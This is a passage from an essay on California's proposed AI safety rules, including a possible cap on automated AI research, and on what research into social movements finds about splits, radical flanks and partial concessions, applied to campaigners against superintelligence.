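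Some of the less dramatic recommendations could matter for a cap. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, show that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. To set and enforce a limit on automated research, a state would need the figures on computing power.

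The panel wanted the state to hold the power to cap research in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the appeal of a grassroots campaign, quotes the panel: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners support the rest of the report but want the legislature to impose the cap at once, because the technology moves faster than government and the danger may become clear too late.

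They disagree with the panel about who should bear the burden of proof. Lifting the whaling moratorium required a three-quarters majority, so disagreement protected whales. Under the panel's plan, research would continue until officials decided that the risk had become material, so disagreement would favour the companies. Under an immediate cap, companies would instead have to persuade the state to raise it.

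Alexander sided with the campaigners. On Astral Codex Ten he called Newsom's plan a good start, regretted that the cap was only a vague possibility, and directed readers to the campaign's website. His support is consistent with "Against SURA", since a legal cap would bind careless companies in California as well as careful ones. It would not bind companies elsewhere, and some California companies might move their research out of the state. But many of the largest AI companies are based in California, so a cap could affect much of the industry even without a federal law.

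It would also be a chance to apply Bullock's test to Anthropic. Amodei has said states should be free to go further than Congress, and he wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But he prefers waiting periods and capability thresholds to caps on computing power, so he could oppose a Californian cap without contradicting his essay.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates and Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor in January, support the recommendations. State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has one on safety standards and evaluations. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for such laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's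 *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Newsom expected Becerra to decide whether to call one. Becerra promised in November to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but did not mention a cap.

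## What research finds when movements divide

The history of a single movement cannot show whether division keeps a movement from reaching its goal. American abolitionists split in 1840 and slavery ended twenty-five years later, while opponents of vivisection split in 1898 and still have no ban. To learn what splits do, researchers have to compare many movements, including some that did not split, or run experiments that change only one feature of a movement.

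### Gamson's 53 protest groups

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known comparison in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew a random sample of 53 from the American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. Historians mostly write about movements that became famous, so a random sample gives a fairer picture of how often protest fails.

Gamson judged each group's success by whether its opponents had come to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and by whether those people had gained any of the advantages it sought. He classed a group with both as a success and a group with neither as collapsed. He called acceptance without gains "co-optation" and gains without acceptance "preemption".

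Goldstone (2004) points out that under this scheme a movement can succeed in one sense without achieving any of its policy goals. An anti-vivisection society that won a seat on a Home Office committee while experiments multiplied would have counted as a partial success, though few abolitionists would agree.

Groups that broke into factions succeeded less often than united ones. Groups with a single issue did better than those with several, which Gamson discussed in a chapter called "The Strategy of Thinking Small". Groups that wanted to displace their opponents, and not just change what they did, rarely won. Abolitionist demands can be of either kind. A university could survive a ban on animal experiments, but a ban on superintelligence might close a company founded to build it.

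Other sociologists reanalysed the 53 cases and disagreed about what mattered. In 1979 Steedly and Foley weighed several characteristics at once and found that groups were helped most by not trying to displace their opponents, but also by having allies and avoiding factions. A year later Goldstone set aside the groups that wanted to displace their opponents and found that nearly all the others had eventually won something, however they were organised. He thought the timing of their victories depended on national crises such as wars and depressions. If he is right, splits made little difference. Gamson disputed this. With only 53 groups, coding a few cases differently could change the answer.

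None of these analyses can easily separate the effects of a split from its causes, because a losing group has more to quarrel about. Twenty years of failed bills helped cause the split between Cobbe and Coleridge. Success can also divide a movement, as it did the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1865.

The groups that split may also have had other weaknesses. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, say infighting comes before factions form, but deny that disagreement alone makes a split inevitable. Some groups manage their quarrels, and those that cannot may also be bad at raising money or choosing targets. Their splits would then be a sign of the problems that defeated them.

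Many academics nonetheless share Gamson's view of factions. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), experts named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. Their opinion is useful, but it is not independent evidence, since many of them will have learned it from the same literature.

### Civil rights and the money of frightened donors

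Some divisions might help a movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied what he called "radical flank effects", the ways radicals' actions help or harm moderates in the same movement. His *Radical Flank Effects* defines a group as radical according to how far outside audiences see its aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. An organisation can therefore be radical in one decade and moderate in the next, as happened to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP).

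In a 1988 book, Haines tracked the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. He ranked them from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. The income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that radicals had made white donors more willing to fund the movement's moderates, rather than driving them away from the cause.

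In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Mary Nell Morgan (1990) found serious gaps in Haines's evidence. Of his income data, 46 percent was estimated or missing. He also argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers had made moderates more acceptable, but neither was among the seven organisations in his data. Also, a movement in the news every night would probably have attracted donations even without a radical wing.

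Haines also looked at legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met demands the moderate organisations had long made. But nobody can say how much of the pressure came from people who frightened Congress and how much from peaceful marchers.

Money is also only a means to an end, as Chenoweth and Schock (2015) argue in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* They cite research by Omar Wasow, who found that American counties near violent protests in the 1960s and 1970s voted more Republican, while peaceful protests moved voters towards the Democrats. A radical flank could therefore increase moderates' funding while making them lose elections. In Gamson's sample, groups were no more likely to win when a more militant organisation was pursuing the same interests.

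### Radical tactics and radical demands

In most of the cases above, abolitionists had radical demands, but only some of them used radical tactics. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) studied the two separately in online experiments with 2,772 people.

In the first experiment, each participant read one of four descriptions of an animal rights group, which combined two goals with two sets of tactics. The group wanted either better farms and less meat-eating, or for people to stop consuming animals altogether. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

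The second experiment repeated the design with climate groups. The radical demand was to stop using fossil fuels within a year instead of phasing out some uses over 15 years. The radical tactics consisted of damaging companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

The table shows average ratings of the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animals: other group peaceful | Animals: other group used radical tactics | Climate: other group peaceful | Climate: other group used radical tactics |
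|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification with the group | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderates looked more reasonable beside people who threw stones, and participants identified with them more. Support for the moderates rose very little, by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. The radicals lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal experiment, radical tactics cut the radicals' own support from 3.94 to 2.99, roughly four times the moderates' gain.

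Radical demands reduced a group's own support even more and helped the moderates less. Support for the animal group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it demanded an end to all consumption of animals. The demand made participants identify somewhat more with the moderates, but it had no significant overall effect on support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, the radical demand had no significant effect on any rating of the moderates.

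This counts against the argument, which Barkow accepts, that an extreme demand makes other reforms look moderate, but the experiments don't refute it. Among participants who read only about peaceful animal groups, support for the moderates was slightly higher when the other group wanted abolition (5.12 against 4.90). Abolitionists also expect their demands to take years to change what people consider normal, and no one could detect that in a single online session.

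Simpson and colleagues admit that their method may favour the moderates, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could hardly avoid comparing them. Other experiments have given less consistent results:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes tests of protests that blocked an office building, stopped public transport or damaged infrastructure. They reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and did nothing for a more moderate group.
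- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, used fake newspaper articles. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in their first study, which had 485 participants and concerned sustainable food at a British university. In the second, with 455 participants and a protest against fracking in the United States, it only lowered support for the radicals.
- Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement.

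The most consistent result is that the radicals themselves lose support. Moderates gain a little or nothing, and researchers dispute the effect on the cause as a whole. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on protests against AI.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing its overhead gantries. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, used the campaign as a test outside the laboratory. Because it knew the dates in advance, it could have the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The survey used Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, as the moderate group.

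Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, the moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 more points of support and 0.14 more points of identification. These links are statistically significant but small.

The annual United Nations climate conference opened the day before the protests began, so people who followed the news that fortnight would have heard about both, which makes the result harder to interpret. Social Change Lab argues against the conference as the explanation because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, and coverage of the conference should have raised support for both. This argument is reasonable but incomplete,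 because the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests.

Policy support rose over the two weeks, which the researchers attribute to the conference. They also saw weak signs that the protests had hardened opinion on both sides and made people who already disliked climate groups slightly less willing to back climate policies. This hardening could matter more than the moderates' popularity to a campaign that needs a law passed.

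The survey was later published in *Nature Sustainability*. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents it as evidence for the radical flank effect but does not mention the conference when summarising the result. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in reading the result favourably.

Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. The campaign against superintelligence is small, and outsiders can easily confuse PauseAI with Stop AI.

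### Armed flanks

In the largest comparison of this kind, Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. These campaigns had much bigger aims than ending one practice: they tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The 3.5 percent figure on which Stop AI relies comes from Erica Chenoweth's earlier research.

| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
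|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| From inside the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| From outside the movement | 19 | 10 (53%) |

The difference between 60 and 46 percent is not statistically significant. Armed groups from inside the movement looked more harmful than those from outside, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. They found no sign that armed groups helped.

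Chenoweth and Schock did find that armed flanks may do indirect harm. Campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one in countries of the same size, and larger campaigns won more often. Violence may have discouraged people from taking part. But they concede that the causation may also run the other way, since activists who cannot draw large crowds may be more tempted to take up arms.

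In a wider review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are less clear. These findings are of little use to PauseAI in judging the effects of blocking a doorway, which involves no violence.

Moderates can sometimes protect themselves by keeping their distance from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock cite Deana Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, in which moderate organisations could benefit from radicals' extreme rhetoric but had to dissociate themselves once the radicals turned violent. In the Texas women's movement, moderates who publicly distanced themselves from radicals found it easier to approach politicians. AI campaigners similarly rushed to condemn the attack on Sam Altman's home. *Strength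 in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical flanks tend to make a movement's centre look moderate by comparison, while strong ones are more likely to hurt the movement's credibility, muddle its message and provoke a backlash.

### How a partial offer divides a coalition

A government or an industry can also exploit a movement's divisions by offering a partial measure. In an invented example, 100 people campaign against a practice. Fifty will stop campaigning if 30 percent of it ends, 30 will stop if 60 percent ends, and 20 will continue until all of it ends. If the government can tolerate fewer than 60 campaigners, it can end 30 percent of the practice and keep the rest, because only 50 campaigners will remain.

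The government needs to offer only 30 percent, because 50 people then go home and the 50 who remain are too few to trouble it. If the three groups instead contain 35, 45 and 20 people, 65 remain after an offer of 30 percent, so the government has to offer 60 percent.

| Offer | Still active if the groups are 50, 30 and 20 | Still active if they are 35, 45 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
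| 30% of the practice ends | 50 | 65 |
| 60% of the practice ends | 20 | 20 |
| All of it ends | 0 | 0 |

The offer doubled because 15 people demanded more. Both movements had the same number of abolitionists, so the abolitionists could gain more by persuading moderates to hold out than by refusing every offer on their own, and persuasion is easier for people who have not walked out. Reformists would answer that holding out is a gamble. If the government would rather face 65 opponents than end 60 percent of the practice, everyone loses the 30 percent they could have had if those 15 had not demanded more.

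Suppose instead that all 100 would settle for 60 percent but no less. An offer of 30 percent would satisfy nobody, so the government has no reason to make it. The movement gets nothing until the government offers 60 percent, which ends the dispute.

Kathleen Cunningham, a political scientist, found a similar pattern among movements seeking independence or self-government for a region or people. *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (Cunningham 2011) reports that governments made concessions to divided movements at a much higher rate than to united ones, and that more division brought more concessions. But concessions to united movements seemed to settle disputes better. She infers that governments make concessions partly as a bargaining tactic, and not only to end the dispute.

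Her finding complicates the usual advice to stay united, because a divided movement may get something sooner, which reformists value. Whether the small concession leads to a larger one depends on what the satisfied people do next. In the first version of the example, the remaining 50 would need ten recruits to force a new offer. The concession would supply them if it brought in new members, but not if it persuaded the public that the problem was solved. Build-down had the second effect on some of the nuclear freeze's supporters.

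The example assumes that the government knows how many people each offer would satisfy. A real government has to guess, and may make a small offer to find out. The offer may also create new divisions. *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures* (Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham, 2016) found that governments' concessions and repression both help explain why ethnic political movements break up.

Division can also make a movement harder to negotiate with. Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, argues that this is because a faction that accepts a deal cannot promise that the others will honour it, and because it is uncertain what each faction wants. She found that divided self-determination movements were much more likely to end in civil war. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, linked having more competing factions to more violence against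 the state and between the factions.

These results should not be applied directly to campaigners against cages or whaling, who do not have armies. But their opponents face the same bargaining problem. American egg producers agreed with the Humane Society in 2011 to support a bill, and then had to fight the Humane Farming Association over it. A company that slows its AI research to satisfy moderate critics could likewise still face opposition from Stop AI.

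### What brings factions together

A common threat is one of the better-supported explanations for why groups form coalitions. The sociologist Nella Van Dyke studied protests by American college students between 1930 and 1990. Local threats, such as a hostile college administration, led groups within one movement to protest together, while wider threats brought different movements together. Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell found that American suffragists and temperance campaigners, despite their different goals, also allied more readily when they faced political setbacks.

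A threat brings abolitionists and reformists together only if it endangers both. A company's offer to slow down might look like a danger to abolitionists and an opportunity to reformists, and would then divide them.

Shared members also help, because someone who belongs to two groups can vouch for each to the other. But such ties did not prevent a break over illegal protest between PauseAI and Stop AI, whose founders met through PauseAI. Groups can sometimes help each other without a formal alliance. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg, suggests that when radical and moderate climate groups stress the same grievances, the radicals attract attention that the moderates can use.

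A major funder can hold a coalition together or change its goals. According to *The Price of Civil Rights*, the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, steered its agenda in the early twentieth century away from fighting lynching and mob violence and towards education. The Future of Life Institute might be able to keep its grantees on good terms, since groups with the same main funder have a reason not to attack each other. It could also push them towards the conditional ban it supports, whatever their members prefer.

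In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests looked for lessons for AI in the European campaign against genetically modified crops, studying its history for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. Environmental groups, consumer groups, churches and farmers opposed the crops together. Opposition rose sharply after 1996, when the crops arrived in Europe during the scare over mad cow disease, and supermarkets withdrew the products. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1999 to 2002, and strict rules followed. By 2018 Europe grew less than 100,000 hectares of modified crops a year, against more than 70 million in the United States.

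The researcher concluded that small protests could work, and advised AI campaigners to seek allies among artists and avoid sabotage, but thought a pause on AI unlikely in the short term because the protesters had few political allies. That was a fair judgement in 2023, though a bill in Congress now proposes a moratorium and a permanent ban. The advice about artists also looks sound, since illustrators joined PauseAI's London march in 2026.

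The comparison with genetically modified crops is weaker on how a halt would spread. Each European government could ban the crops on its own, and a few determined countries could block approvals for the whole European Union, but a country that halts AI development alone cannot stop the work elsewhere. Opponents of the crops also found it easier to stay united, because shoppers gained little from the crops and the industry had no popular compromise to offer.
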